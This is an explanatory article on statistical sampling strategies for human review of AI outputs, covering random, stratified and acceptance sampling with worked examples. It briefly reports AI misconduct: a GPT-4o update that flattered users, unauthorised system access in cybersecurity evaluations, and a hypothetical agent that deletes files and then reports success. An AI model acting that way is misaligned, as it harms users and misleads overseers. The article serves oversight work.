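# Sampling strategies for human review of AI model outputs

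## What reviewers are looking for and how success is measured

In human review of AI outputs, people read a selection of what an AI system has produced to find harmful results and judge how common they are. Companies that run chatbots and AI agents do this, and so do outside evaluators. They read only a selection because a popular assistant writes far more in a day than its reviewers could read in a year. A sampling strategy is the rule a team uses to choose which outputs people will read. Most of these rules are older than language models. Auditors, survey statisticians, lawyers and content moderators developed them for invoices, households, documents and posts.

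### Why people still read outputs

Language models can now read nearly everything that other models write, at low cost. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Pinterest in which a language model labels more than a million posts a day for policy violations, at about a twentieth of the cost of human review. Pinterest still sends a random subsample of each day's posts to human reviewers.

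Verdicts from model judges need checking. A model judge is a language model that assesses another model's output, and two judges can disagree about the same output. Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, gave six judges the same 356 English responses from a chatbot. The judges were fairly reliable on overt harms such as violence but poor on advice in regulated fields such as finance. One of them, Claude Haiku 4.5, rated most of the advice responses unsafe on the grounds that a language model should not give such advice. All six are weaker than the best models of late 2026, and a stronger judge would presumably make fewer mistakes. But this dispute is over what should count as a failure, which a better model does not settle for the people who run the system.

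The direction of a judge's errors matters too. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares the verdicts of one judge, GPT-4o-mini, with human labels on 200 responses. They agree on 93%, but in 13 of the 14 disagreements the judge passed a response that people had labelled unsafe. People had labelled 112 responses unsafe, so the judge missed about 12% of them. *UDHRBench* (2026), a benchmark on human rights, reports the same tendency in three judges and the opposite in another. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026) tested judges on 35,508 responses and found that their errors varied by category of harm in ways that overall accuracy did not reveal. Reviewers can find the unsafe responses a judge missed only if they read some of the outputs it passed.

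Some failures have no detector, meaning no program or model that flags outputs as possible failures. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter its users, fuel their anger and urge them into impulsive acts. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the automated evaluations had looked good and users in a small trial had liked the new version. No evaluation required for release measured sycophancy. A few expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway and began to withdraw it three days later. The testers' vague unease hardly amounted to catching the problem, but it was the only evidence about the model's behaviour that pointed to one.

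Reading also has to come first in practice, because someone must see a failure before anyone can build a detector for it. *How many examples do I need for an eval?*, a guide for developers, recommends starting with about 100 varied session records to learn how an application fails, and then labelling 100 to 200 examples of each kind of failure to validate a model judge.

### The terms

An *output* is the unit a reviewer reads, which may be one response, one conversation, or the full record of one agent task. Auditors call this the sampling unit, which the Australian standard-setter AUASB defines as the individual items that make up a population. The choice of unit can limit what a reviewer sees. For example, if an agent deleted a customer's files halfway through a task and then reported success, a reviewer who read only the final message would miss the deletion.

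A *serious failure* is an output harmful enough that a single case calls for action. Clumsy phrasing and small factual errors don't count, because a team cares about how often they occur rather than about any one instance.

*Prevalence* is the share of all outputs that are serious failures. Dobi and colleagues instead measure the share of views that went to violating posts, because some posts reach far more people than others. A conversation with an assistant usually has one reader, so counting outputs comes close to counting the people affected.

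The *review budget* is the number of outputs that people can check in a given period. Two measures describe how well a strategy spends it. *Recall* is the share of all serious failures that the strategy brings to light. *Yield* is the share of reviewed outputs that turn out to be serious failures; specialists in document search call it precision. With $F$ serious failures in total, a budget of $n$ reviews and $k$ failures found,

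$$\text{recall} = \frac{k}{F}, \qquad \text{yield} = \frac{k}{n}.$$

*TREC 2016 Total Recall Track Overview* (Grossman, Cormack and Roegiest, 2017) describes a contest for search methods whose users, including lawyers who must hand over documents, want recall as close to 100% as practicable. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tracks the complement of recall, the share of wrong answers that nobody reviewed. The review budget limits the recall any strategy can reach. The paper's benchmark contains 360 wrong answers, so even a perfect ordering reaches a recall of only 40% with 144 reviews. When there are fewer failures than reviews, the limit is instead on yield, the share of reviews that find a failure.

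A team knows its yield as soon as the last reviewer finishes, but it can't compute recall without knowing $F$, which includes the failures nobody has read.

A machine gives every output a *screening score*, which estimates how likely the output is to be a failure. An *inclusion probability* is the known chance that an output is picked for review. If a conversation had a 1 in 500 chance of being picked, the team counts it as 500 conversations when working out a total.

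### Discovery and estimation

Review has two aims, and a sampling strategy can serve one well and the other badly. *Discovery* means finding failures, which a team must do before it can fix them, warn anyone about them or build a detector. *Estimation* means measuring how common failures are, which helps a team decide whether a system is fit for release or whether a fix worked.

Suppose a pharmacy's AI assistant has held 50,000 conversations and gave dangerous advice in 500 of them, or 1%. The reviewers have time to read 1,000. They choose 1,000 that mention a dose and find 150 dangerous ones, for a yield of 15% and a recall of 30%. The pharmacy can now call those 150 customers. But applying the 15% to all 50,000 conversations would give an estimate of 7,500 failures, fifteen times the true number. If the reviewers had instead picked 1,000 conversations at random, they would have found about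 ten dangerous ones. They would have correctly estimated a prevalence near 1%, but left about 490 dangerous conversations unread.

The keyword search fails as an estimate because conversations that never mention a dose had no chance of being selected, and no later calculation can correct for their absence. Reading the 2,000 outputs with the highest screening scores has the same problem, however good the scores are. Dobi and colleagues avoid it by using the score only to raise or lower each post's chance of selection, never to zero, and then weighting each sampled post by the inverse of that chance.

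Auditors have the same rule. The handbook chapter *ISA 530 (REDRAFTED) AUDIT SAMPLING* separates audit sampling from the selection of specific items, because auditors cannot project errors in hand-picked items onto the whole population as they can errors in a sample. However, their term "discovery sampling" can mislead, because by the definitions above it belongs to estimation. AccountingTools' *Discovery sampling definition* describes it as a check for whether a rare error exists at all, but an auditor who finds none draws a conclusion about a rate, namely that the error rate is below a set limit.

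Researchers who test models before release face the same choice. Some methods estimate how likely each prompt is to draw out a harmful response. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) skips this estimate and ranks the prompts left unresolved by a shallow first round, so that testers can look harder for the failures they missed. Asking which approach is more efficient in general makes little sense, because the two have different objectives. Under the PCAOB's *AS 2315*, the American standard on audit sampling, one sample is more efficient than another only if it achieves the same objectives with fewer items.

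### Failure types and instances

"Finding failures" is itself ambiguous. It can mean finding one example of each failure type, or finding every instance.

*Evaluation-as-Search* (2026) collects 1,049 cases in which AI meeting assistants made claims that the meeting record did not support. All but one fall into eight types, from overconfident paraphrase of ambiguous wording (286 cases) down to unsupported lists of who took part (35). A developer who wants to know what goes wrong could learn most of it from eight well-chosen cases, but someone who has to correct the minutes needs all 1,049.

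The better strategy for one of the two goals can be the worse one for the other. Suppose there are 100 failures, 90 of one type and one each of ten other types. A strategy that finds only the 90 has a recall of 90% but uncovers one of the eleven types, while a strategy that finds one failure of each type has a recall of 11% but uncovers them all. Recall as defined above counts instances, so the first strategy scores higher. Which strategy is better depends on how the findings will be used. A developer can often fix a whole type of failure after seeing a few examples, but warning the people affected requires finding the individual instances.

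Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, put the search for types into mathematics. Let $\text{fail}(A)$ be 1 if output $A$ contains a failure and 0 otherwise. Let $\text{unseen}(A, H)$ be 1 if that failure is of a type absent from $H$, the failures that testers have already observed. The product of the two is 1 only for a new type of failure, and the quantity of interest after $t$ outputs is the chance that the next one is such a case:

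$$R_t = P\big(\text{fail}(A_{t+1}) \cdot \text{unseen}(A_{t+1}, H_t) = 1 \mid \text{everything observed so far}\big).$$

Statisticians call this the missing mass. The idea goes back to a 1953 paper by I. J. Good, and the usual example is a naturalist who wants to know how likely the next animal is to belong to an unrecorded species. $R_t$ never rises during testing, because each new type moves into $H$. Prevalence does not fall with it, so a system can keep failing just as often after testers stop finding new types of failure.

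All of this needs a rule for when two failures are of the same type, and Li and colleagues leave that rule fairly open. A team can use a fixed list of categories, measure how similar two outputs are, or call a failure new if none of its existing fixes would have prevented it. The last rule is probably the most useful for a developer, because it counts a failure as new only when there is work to do. A fixed list covers only the types somebody has thought of. *Towards Automated Error Discovery* (2025), a study of conversational AI, therefore separates known error types, which have a name and a definition, from unknown types, which have neither.

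### The running example

All the calculations that follow use the same example. An assistant has held 10 million conversations, each counted as one output. Of these, 100 are serious failures, a prevalence of 1 in 100,000. The review budget is 2,000 conversations, or 0.02% of the total. The reviewers do not know how many failures there are; the number is given here so that each strategy's recall can be calculated. A perfect strategy would find all 100 in its 2,000 reviews, a yield of 5%.

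The example's numbers are invented but plausible. *From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration* (2026) reports that 28 annotators reviewed 1,173 conversations for one release of a conversational assistant. Failures can also be very rare. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports six runs with unauthorised access to real systems among 141,006, about 1 in 23,500. The example assumes that reviewers judge everything they read correctly, though real reviewers sometimes make mistakes. It doesn't specify how the failures are spread across topics or how well a detector can identify them, because these facts affect each strategy differently.

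### The strategies

*How can I efficiently sample production traces for review?* (Husain and Shankar, 2025) arranges the common ways of choosing session records from most exploratory to most targeted, and the list below roughly follows that order. Some of these methods began with purposes other than finding bad outputs. Active learning, for example, uses scarce human labels to improve a model, as Park and colleagues point out.

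- Random sampling, the basic tool of survey statistics and auditing, gives every output the same chance of selection.
- Stratified sampling, also from survey statistics, divides the outputs into non-overlapping groups, called strata, and draws a chosen number from each.
- Weighted sampling gives some outputs a higher known chance than others, as auditors do in monetary unit sampling, where, in the example of the accountancy body ACCA, a balance of $50 counts as 50 units.
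- Review of flagged outputs, the everyday method of content moderation, sends people whatever a detector has singled out.
- Anomaly selection, familiar from fraud detection, picks the outputs least like the rest, such as unusually long sessions.
- Selection by disagreement or uncertainty, which comes from active learning, picks outputs on which several models reach different verdicts or one model is unsure.
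- Selection by reward margin borrows from the training of language models on human preferences: a reward model, trained on those preferences, scores how good each response is, and reviewers go by the gap between two scores or between one score and a cut-off.
- Adaptive search, which lawyers use to sift documents in litigation, lets each reviewer's verdict guide the choice of what to read next.

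## Random sampling

A simple random sample is easy to draw. *Using Statistical Sampling* (Conley and Fink, 1992), a guide for evaluators at the US Government Accountability Office, describes a method that needs only the last digits of a serial number. To choose 2,000 of 10 million consecutively numbered conversations, a team could pick two four-digit endings at random and read every conversation whose number has either ending.

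Haphazard picking isn't random, because the person picking may favour short or tidy records without noticing. Conley and Fink also forbid evaluators to replace a missing record with one that is easier to find. Conversation logs need the same rule, because people may be more likely to delete a conversation that went badly.

### The chance of finding a failure

Let $p$ be the prevalence. One randomly chosen output has a probability of $1-p$ of not being a serious failure. If a team draws $n$ outputs independently, the chance that none of them is a failure is $(1-p)^n$, so

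$$P(\text{at least one failure}) = 1-(1-p)^n.$$

In the running example $p$ is 1 in 100,000 and $n$ is 2,000, which gives $1-0.99999^{2000} \approx 0.02$. The reviewers have about a 2% chance of finding any of the 100 failures. For a 95% chance they need an $n$ that brings $(1-p)^n$ down to 0.05:

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p} = 300{,}000.$$

That is 150 times the budget. A team reading 2,000 of these conversations a week would need almost three years to get through them and would find, on average, three of the 100 failures. The expected recall of a random sample equals the share of outputs the team reads, which is 0.02% for a sample of 2,000.

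The runs with unauthorised access that Anthropic reported were less rare than this, but 2,000 random reviews would still have had only about an 8% chance of including one. The odds improve quickly as failures become more common:

| Failures among 10 million | Prevalence | Chance that 2,000 random reviews find one or more | Reviews for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.001% | 2% | 300,000 |
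| 1,000 | 0.01% | 18% | 30,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 86% | 3,000 |
| 15,000 | 0.15% | 95% | 2,000 |
| 100,000 | 1% | over 99.9% | 300 |

### What a clean sample rules out

About 98 times in 100, the 2,000 reviews will find no failures. The obvious estimate of the prevalence is then zero. The usual margin of error can't show how far off that estimate might be, because it is calculated from variation within the sample, and a sample without failures has none. A text on auditing statistics from National Academies Press describes the same problem in samples of accounts that contain no errors.

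A better approach is to ask how high the prevalence could be before a clean sample became implausible. If "implausible" means a chance below 5%, the limit is the $p$ that solves $(1-p)^n = 0.05$. Taking logarithms gives $n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$, and since $\ln(1-p)$ is very close to $-p$ when $p$ is small,

$$p_{\max} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

By the rule of three, if a complication has not occurred in any of $n$ patients, its true risk is, with 95% confidence, no higher than 3 divided by $n$. The classic statement of the rule is in a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand, "If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?". Eypasch (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommends that paper to surgeons and applies the rule to published series of keyhole operations. None of the series reported a major vascular injury that led to death or the loss of a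 limb. Depending on the series, this was compatible with a risk of 4 in 1,000 or of 12 in 100. The approximation works even for small samples. With 20 patients it gives an upper limit of 15%, and the exact limit is 14%.

For the assistant, $3/2{,}000$ is 0.15%, so 2,000 reviews that find no serious failures are still consistent with 15,000 of them. A team that truthfully reported no failures in 2,000 randomly chosen conversations would also have had an 82% chance of finding none if the assistant had ten times as many failures.

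*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, a 2002 paper in the *American Statistician*, argues that a cautious estimate can backfire when used in further calculations. A company that relied on the 15,000 and hired investigators for that many cases would hire 150 times too many. A team also can't rank two assistants by their upper limits, because the limit depends on how many outputs people read as well as on how the assistant behaves. Eypasch makes the same point about surgery, where a small series of operations has a higher limit than a large one even if the procedure is no more dangerous.

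The paper's alternative is a Bayesian method, which starts from a probability distribution expressing what is known before the sampling, called a prior, and updates it with the results. The estimate depends heavily on the prior. With the same 2,000 reviews that found no failures, two standard priors meant to express ignorance, the uniform and the Jeffreys prior, give average estimates of about 5,000 and 2,500 failures. A prior based on real information is more helpful. If the team had found three failures in 300,000 random conversations with the assistant's previous version and pooled those conversations with the new reviews, it would estimate about 100 failures. That estimate is reliable only if the two versions behave alike.

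### When the size of the population matters

The detection formula treats the draws as independent, but reviewers don't read the same conversation twice. Each clean one they remove slightly raises the share of failures among the rest. With $F$ failures among $N$ outputs, the exact chance of missing them all is

$$P(\text{no failures found}) = \binom{N-F}{n} \Big/ \binom{N}{n}.$$

In the running example, a company with 10 million conversations can ignore this correction, because it makes no visible difference to the 2% chance and lowers the number of reviews needed for a 95% chance only from 300,000 to 295,000. GAO's current financial audit manual (2026) treats the effect as generally small unless the sample exceeds a tenth of the population. Above that, the correction can save a substantial share of the reviews. In Conley and Fink's example of 500 items with five errors, 225 random reviews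 are enough for a 95% chance of finding one, compared with about 300 for the same 1% error rate in an unlimited population. That saving is useful to someone who has to check 500 agent runs.

Factories used to inspect a fixed percentage of every batch, in the mistaken belief that this gave the same protection whatever the batch size. *Statistical Quality Control* gives an example in which 4% of the parts are defective and the inspector accepts a batch only if a 10% sample has no defects. A batch of 50 passes 81% of the time, and a batch of 1,000 passes less than 2% of the time. The number of items inspected matters far more than their share of the batch. Similarly, if reviewers read 1% of conversations, an assistant with 10,000 conversations a month would get 100 reviews, which have a 63% chance of including a failure that occurs in 1 in 100 conversations. An assistant with 10 million conversations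 a month would get 100,000 reviews, enough to detect much rarer failures.

### Discovery sampling

Auditors apply the detection formula in discovery sampling, mostly to guard against fraud. As Conley and Fink describe it, the evaluator first chooses an intolerable error rate and the probability of catching at least one error if the rate is that high. The evaluator then looks up the sample size in a table and examines random items until an error appears or the sample runs out. If no error appears, the evaluator concludes, with the chosen confidence, that the rate is below the limit. An error may lead to a review of the whole population.

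The evaluator can conclude from that first error only that the sample no longer supports the claim that the error rate is below 1%. Conley and Fink write that it shows the rate to be at least as high as the intolerable one, but their own table contradicts this. If a population of 500 contains a single error, a rate of 0.2%, a sample of 225 has a 45% chance of including it.

Auditors use the same arithmetic to test whether staff follow a required procedure, such as approving an invoice before payment. GAO's manual sets the tolerable rate of deviations at 5% for these tests. A sample of 45 items with no deviations gives 90% confidence that the rate is no higher than that, and 58 items give about 95%. The samples are small because 5% is a generous limit. For the assistant, the same limit would allow 500,000 serious failures. Auditors can also accept the lower confidence level because, as GAO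 points out, they usually have other evidence about the same procedures from interviews, observation and further tests.

Finding one deviation in a sample considerably raises the upper limit on the deviation rate. For a sample of 300 items, McGraw Hill's *Sample Evaluation Table for 5 Percent Risk of Overreliance* gives an upper limit, at 95% confidence, of 1.0% with no deviations, 1.6% with one and 2.1% with two. In a sample of 2,000 conversations, finding one serious failure instead of none raises the upper limit from about 15,000 to about 24,000 failures in the whole population.

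Under GAO's rules, an auditor who expected no deviations in a sample of 45 and finds one can no longer support a 5% limit on the deviation rate, but can still support a 10% limit. The auditor may then raise the assessed risk from low to moderate. After two deviations, the auditor has to conclude that the procedure isn't working. The auditor must investigate the cause in both cases, because a deviation during a change of staff may mean something different from one in a normal week.

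Auditors may not draw more items and consult the same table again, because a second chance weakens the test. Suppose the true deviation rate is exactly 5%. A sample of 45 then contains no deviations about 10% of the time, which is the risk the auditor accepted. GAO's table also allows one deviation in 78 items. If the auditor responded to a single deviation in the first 45 items by reading another 33 and applying the 78-item limit, the overall chance of passing would rise to about 14%. An AI team makes the same mistake if it keeps sampling after a bad result until the numbers look acceptable.

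### Acceptance sampling

Manufacturers use acceptance sampling to decide whether to take a batch of parts. An inspector draws $n$ parts at random and accepts the batch if the number of defective parts is at most $c$, the acceptance number. *Attribute Sampling Plans*, a textbook chapter, compares plans by their operating characteristic curves, which plot the probability of acceptance against the share of defective parts. The supplier cares about the chance that a good batch is rejected (the producer's risk), and the customer cares about the chance that a bad one is accepted (the consumer's risk). For batches of 1,000, a plan with $n=134$ and $c=3$ accepts about 97% of batches in which 1% of the parts are defective, and about 8% of those in which 5% are defective. A rejected batch goes back to the supplier, or the inspector checks every part in it.

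Inspectors may take a second sample if the plan provides for one. The chapter describes a two-stage plan that starts with 88 parts. The inspector accepts the batch if at most one is defective and rejects it if four or more are. With two or three defective parts, the inspector checks 88 more and accepts the batch if the two samples contain at most four defective parts in total. The consumer's risk is practically the same as with a single sample of 134 parts, and the average number of parts inspected is smaller. This plan's risks are calculated with the second stage included, whereas the auditor's improvised extension weakens the test because the risk calculation didn't allow for it.

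Since a single serious failure calls for action, zero seems the natural acceptance number for AI outputs. Plans with an acceptance number of zero are common, and ASQ's *Zero Acceptance Number Sampling Plans* lists users in aerospace, defence and medical devices. According to SQC Online's *About Accept-On-Zero (AOZ) Plans*, the US Department of Defense adopted some in 1996, partly to press suppliers for better quality.

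*Statistical Quality Control* describes an "illusion" behind many plans that accept a batch only if the sample has no defects, the belief that a perfect sample means a perfect batch. In its example, inspectors check five parts from each batch of 50 and accept the batch only if all five are good. When 4% of all parts are defective, they reject 18.5% of the batches, and the batches they accept still have 3.6% defective parts. Such a plan can also reject a good system. Suppose a company sets a limit of 0.15% for serious failures and holds back any assistant that shows one in 2,000 test conversations. An assistant with a tenth of that failure rate still has a 26% chance of being held back. Whether that is a flaw depends on how much harm one failure does. For failures that could kill someone, a 26% chance may be reasonable, and the company would want to investigate the failure anyway.

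Conley and Fink doubt that acceptance sampling suits much of an evaluator's work. The method assumes many batches from one steady process, so that the risks average out, whereas an evaluator often judges one population that several departments produced. Unlike a factory, which can return a bad batch at no cost to itself, a company can't take back conversations its users have already had. The method therefore seems better suited to tests before release, when rejection means a delay, than to the review of live conversations.

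### What random sampling does well

A random sample, like a properly weighted one, gives an unbiased estimate of the failure rate, meaning that over many repetitions the average estimate equals the true prevalence. When failures are fairly common, a single sample is enough for a useful estimate. If 1% of the assistant's conversations were failures, reviewers would find about 20 in a random sample of 2,000, and the 95% confidence interval would run from roughly 0.6% to 1.5%.

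An unbiased estimate is much less useful when failures are very rare. In the running example, about 98 samples in 100 give an estimate of zero, and nearly all the others contain one failure, which scales up to 5,000. The estimates average 100, the correct figure, but no single sample of 2,000 can give an estimate close to it.

Random sampling can find failures that nobody knew to look for. A keyword search for dangerous doses would find flattery only by accident. A random sample of conversations from the days after OpenAI's GPT-4o update in April 2025 would have contained flattery in proportion to how often it occurred, though reviewers would still have had to recognise it as a problem.

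The detection formula also shows how common an unforeseen type of failure must be before a team can rely on finding it. With 2,000 random reviews, a type with a prevalence of about 0.15%, or 15,000 conversations in 10 million, has a 95% chance of appearing at least once. At 0.035%, or about 3,500 conversations, the chance is about 50%. These chances apply to each type separately. If there were 20 independent types, each with a prevalence of 0.15%, the chance of seeing all of them would be only about 36%.

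Conley and Fink distinguish a representative sample from a corrective one, which contains as many errors as possible so that someone can fix them. They add that no single sample can be the best at everything. They also want samples to be preventive, meaning that the people under review can't tell which items the reviewer will pick. Random selection is preventive by design, because users can't avoid a random draw the way they can avoid words they know will trigger a review.

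A random sample also provides a baseline for judging other strategies. The pharmacy's keyword search had a yield of 15%, which is hard to interpret without knowing that random reading had a yield of about 1%. When failures are so rare that a random sample contains none, the sample still puts an upper limit on the yield of random reading. Suppose a detector picks 2,000 conversations, of which 20 are serious failures, while 2,000 random ones contain none. The detector's yield is 1%. By the rule of three, the team can be 95% confident that the expected yield of random reading is at most 0.15%, and therefore that the detector improves on chance at least sixfold. This comparison doesn't show how many failures the detector missed. To estimate that, the team would need to review a random sample of the outputs the detector passed.

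### Failures that come in clusters

Failures often share a source, such as one user who keeps asking for the same dangerous thing or one prompt that reliably misleads the model. The detection formula still holds if the team draws conversations individually from the full log, but shared sources matter a great deal when the team draws conversations in groups.

Suppose the assistant has 500,000 users with 20 conversations each. A team picks 100 users at random and reads all their conversations, which again comes to 2,000. If the 100 failures belong to 100 different users, the chance of finding at least one is still about 2%. If five users account for all of them, the chance drops to 0.1%, because the team must pick one of those five. The expected number of failures found is the same in both cases, but in the second the team finds failures less often and finds 20 at once when it does.

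Survey statisticians measure the loss with the design effect. If a team reads $m$ outputs from each group, and $\rho$ is the correlation between outputs in the same group, then $n$ reviews carry roughly as much information as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. The problem is easy to overlook in tests before release, where developers often run each prompt several times. With 200 prompts and ten runs of each, a team has 2,000 responses. If a prompt either always fails or never does, $\rho$ is 1 and the effective sample is 200. A clean result then supports an upper limit of 1.5%, not 0.15%. With $\rho=0.5$ the effective sample is about 360 and the limit about 0.8%. Extra runs are still worth having when a prompt fails only now and then, but they can't replace a wider range of prompts.

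Failures can also cluster in time. The calculations in *Statistical Quality Control* assume either a steady process or a product that is "well mixed" before anyone divides it into batches. Conversation logs are rarely well mixed, because an update can introduce a fault overnight, and a jailbreak (a prompt that gets a model past its safeguards) can spread among users in an afternoon. If all of a month's failures fall on one day out of 30, a team that draws its 2,000 conversations from a single randomly chosen day has a 29 in 30 chance of missing them, however common they were that day.

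## Stratified and weighted sampling

A team worried about one bad day can draw about 67 conversations from each day of the month instead of leaving the mix of days to chance. This is a simple form of stratified sampling, which guarantees that every group appears in the sample. It also lets a team review more outputs from groups where it expects failures, which matters most when failures are rare. The team can still use the sample to make estimates for the whole population if it knows each output's chance of being selected.

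### From strata to an estimate

The team sorts all outputs into strata by something it knows about each of them before anyone reads it, such as the date, the language or a screening score. The team then decides how many reviews each stratum gets and draws that many outputs at random within it. To estimate the total number of failures, it multiplies the failure rate found in each stratum by the stratum's size and adds up the results. If stratum $h$ has $N_h$ outputs, and $n_h$ reviews there turn up $k_h$ failures, the estimate is

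$$\hat F = \sum_h N_h\,\frac{k_h}{n_h}.$$

Because selection within each stratum is random, the estimate is unbiased even if the strata separate failures from other outputs poorly. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) sorted models' answers to exam questions by the models' stated confidence. Many of the models were overconfident, but the simulated audits still estimated GPT-5.5's true accuracy of 80.5% with almost no bias, because confidence was used only to assign answers to strata.

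One reason to stratify is to learn about a small group. If 1% of the assistant's conversations are in Welsh, a random sample of 2,000 contains about 20 of them. If reviewers find no failures in those 20, the upper limit on the Welsh failure rate is 15% by the rule of three. If they review 400 Welsh conversations instead and still find no failures, the limit falls to 0.75%.

The gain in discovery can be much larger. Suppose a screening score places 80 of the assistant's 100 serious failures among the 10,000 highest-scoring conversations, and the other 20 are scattered among the remaining 9,990,000. The team reads 1,000 conversations from the top 10,000 and 1,000 from elsewhere. The failure rate at the top is 0.8%, so the team can expect to find 8 failures, compared with 0.02 if it chose all 2,000 conversations uniformly at random.

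The 1,000 reviews elsewhere will almost certainly find no failures, but that result would still allow a failure rate of up to 0.3%, or about 30,000 failures. This limit is twice what a random sample of 2,000 with no failures would give, because half of the reviews went to the top. The team would have eight failures to act on but a weaker guarantee about nearly all of its conversations.

### Dividing the budget

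Under *proportional allocation*, each stratum's share of the reviews equals its share of the outputs. The top 10,000 would get two of the 2,000 reviews, and the expected number of failures found would stay at 0.02.

The statistician Jerzy Neyman published a rule in 1934 that minimises the variance of the estimate. *Neyman allocation* gives each stratum reviews in proportion to its size times its standard deviation:

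$$n_h = n\,\frac{N_h S_h}{\sum_j N_j S_j}, \qquad S_h \approx \sqrt{p_h(1-p_h)},$$

where $p_h$ is the failure rate in the stratum. The standard deviation $S_h$ is largest when half of the outputs are failures and close to zero when nearly all outputs are alike. A large stratum therefore needs many reviews, but a uniform one needs few for its size. In the example, $N_hS_h$ is about 890 for the top and 14,100 for the rest, so Neyman's rule gives the top 119 reviews.

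The last column below shows the standard deviation of the estimated number of failures, whose true value is 100.

| Plan for 2,000 reviews | Reviews in the top 10,000 | Reviews elsewhere | Expected failures found | Standard deviation of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform random | about 2 | about 1,998 | 0.02 | 707 |
| Proportional | 2 | 1,998 | 0.02 | 705 |
| Neyman | 119 | 1,881 | 1 | 336 |
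| Equal | 1,000 | 1,000 | 8 | 448 |
| Top only | 2,000 | 0 | 16 | no estimate possible |

The best plan for estimation finds one failure on average, while the best plan for discovery finds 16 but provides no evidence about the rest. Equal allocation is a reasonable compromise here, though the standard deviation of its estimate is still more than four times the number being estimated. It finds 400 times as many failures as uniform sampling, but its estimate is only as precise as one from about 5,000 random reviews.

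Equal allocation can also be a poor choice. Choi and colleagues simulated audits of GPT-5.5 with 200 labels. The typical error in the model's estimated accuracy was 4.56 percentage points with equal allocation, 2.46 with proportional allocation and 2.41 with Neyman allocation based on the true variances. Most answers fell into one or two confidence bands, so equal allocation put most of the labels in bands that hardly affected the overall estimate.

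Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, found almost no difference between equal and proportional allocation. On a benchmark of 3,000 academic questions, equal allocation averaged 90.9% of the mean squared error of uniform sampling, and proportional allocation 91.4%. This is probably because most of their strata were equal in size by construction, so the two rules gave similar allocations.

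Equal allocation makes more sense when the aim is to compare strata. *FailureScope* (Saban, 2026) grouped test questions into 25 clusters according to which of 18 models failed them. It then measured how well a small sample could rank a model's weaknesses across the clusters, on a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no better than chance. With 25 questions, proportional allocation scored 0.95 and equal allocation scored 0. From 100 questions on, equal allocation scored slightly higher, at 0.92 against 0.90, because it didn't neglect the small clusters.

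The score of 0.95 probably overstates how well proportional allocation works. Saban's version was supposed to reserve three questions for every cluster, which would take 75 questions. Saban also used the tested model's own results to form the clusters. When he left that model out, the same method scored 0.33 with 25 questions, about the same as random selection. With 50 questions, it scored 0.81, compared with 0.34 for random selection. These results all concern common failures, because he kept only questions that at least one leading model got wrong.

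### When the variances are unknown

Neyman allocation requires the failure rate in each stratum, which is what the team is trying to find out. Statisticians usually start with a pilot, a small first sample that provides rough variances for dividing the remaining budget. Choi and colleagues describe a pilot of ten outputs per stratum. They add half a case to the count of correct answers and one to the pilot's size, so that a stratum where all ten answers are correct isn't estimated to have zero variance.

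This works for exam questions, where about one answer in five is wrong, but not for serious failures. Ten reviews from the assistant's top 10,000 have a 92% chance of containing no failure, even though the failure rate there is 4,000 times the rate elsewhere. In that case, both strata would have the same estimated variance, and the formula would revert to proportional allocation, which gives the top 10,000 about two more reviews.

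Without such an adjustment, the result can be worse. *When and How to Pilot* (2026) shows that, in experiments with two treatment groups, a small pilot can lead Neyman's rule to put all remaining subjects into one group, even though outcomes vary in both. With a finite pilot, the rule's worst-case error has no upper limit. *TS-Neyman* (2026) warns of a related mistake in evaluating models on a fixed budget. If a team always samples the stratum that looks most variable so far, a few odd early results can lead it to keep sampling the wrong one.

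A rough guess at the failure rates can't safely replace a pilot. If the team thought there were 2,000 failures outside the top 10,000 when there were really 20, Neyman's rule would assign 13 reviews to the top 10,000 instead of 119. If the team thought there were no failures outside the top 10,000, the rule would assign all 2,000 reviews to the top 10,000.

Liu and colleagues estimate the variances with a smaller, cheaper model, which answers each question ten times. The method sorts questions into five strata by how much the answers vary in meaning, then estimates each stratum's standard deviation from how often the answers agree. To be safe, it adds 0.75 to each estimate, which can't exceed 0.5 on its own, so the allocation never moves far from proportional. Even so, the mean squared error averaged 83.7% of uniform sampling's, close to the 82.8% achieved with the true variances. Differences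 of a few points are probably noise, because with 100 labels the approximation did better than the theoretical optimum. Across four benchmarks, the method needed between 15% and 28% fewer labels than uniform sampling for the same precision.

A team can also consider how much it trusts a model judge in each stratum. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) assigns fewer human reviews to strata where the judge predicts human ratings well. The savings are largest when the judge is much better in some strata than in others.

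### What to stratify on

Useful strata differ sharply in their failure rates. Merlo, Marchesin and colleagues, in *Reducing Human Effort to Validate LLM Relevance Judgements via Stratified Sampling*, looked for such strata in language models' judgments of whether a document is relevant to a search query. They simulated human checks by looking up the test collections' existing human judgments one at a time until the 95% margin of error was at most 0.05. The best single basis for the strata was the label the model assigned, because each model made more mistakes with some labels than others. The model's probability for the label and its perplexity, which is higher when the model assigns its own text a lower probability, were less informative.

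The savings varied widely. On TREC Robust 2004, a standard test collection, a simple random sample needed about 824 checks to measure the average gap between Qwen3 30B's grades and those of human assessors. Using six strata based on label and probability reduced this to 115 checks, a saving of 86%. On another collection, two strata based on a different model's labels saved only 12%.

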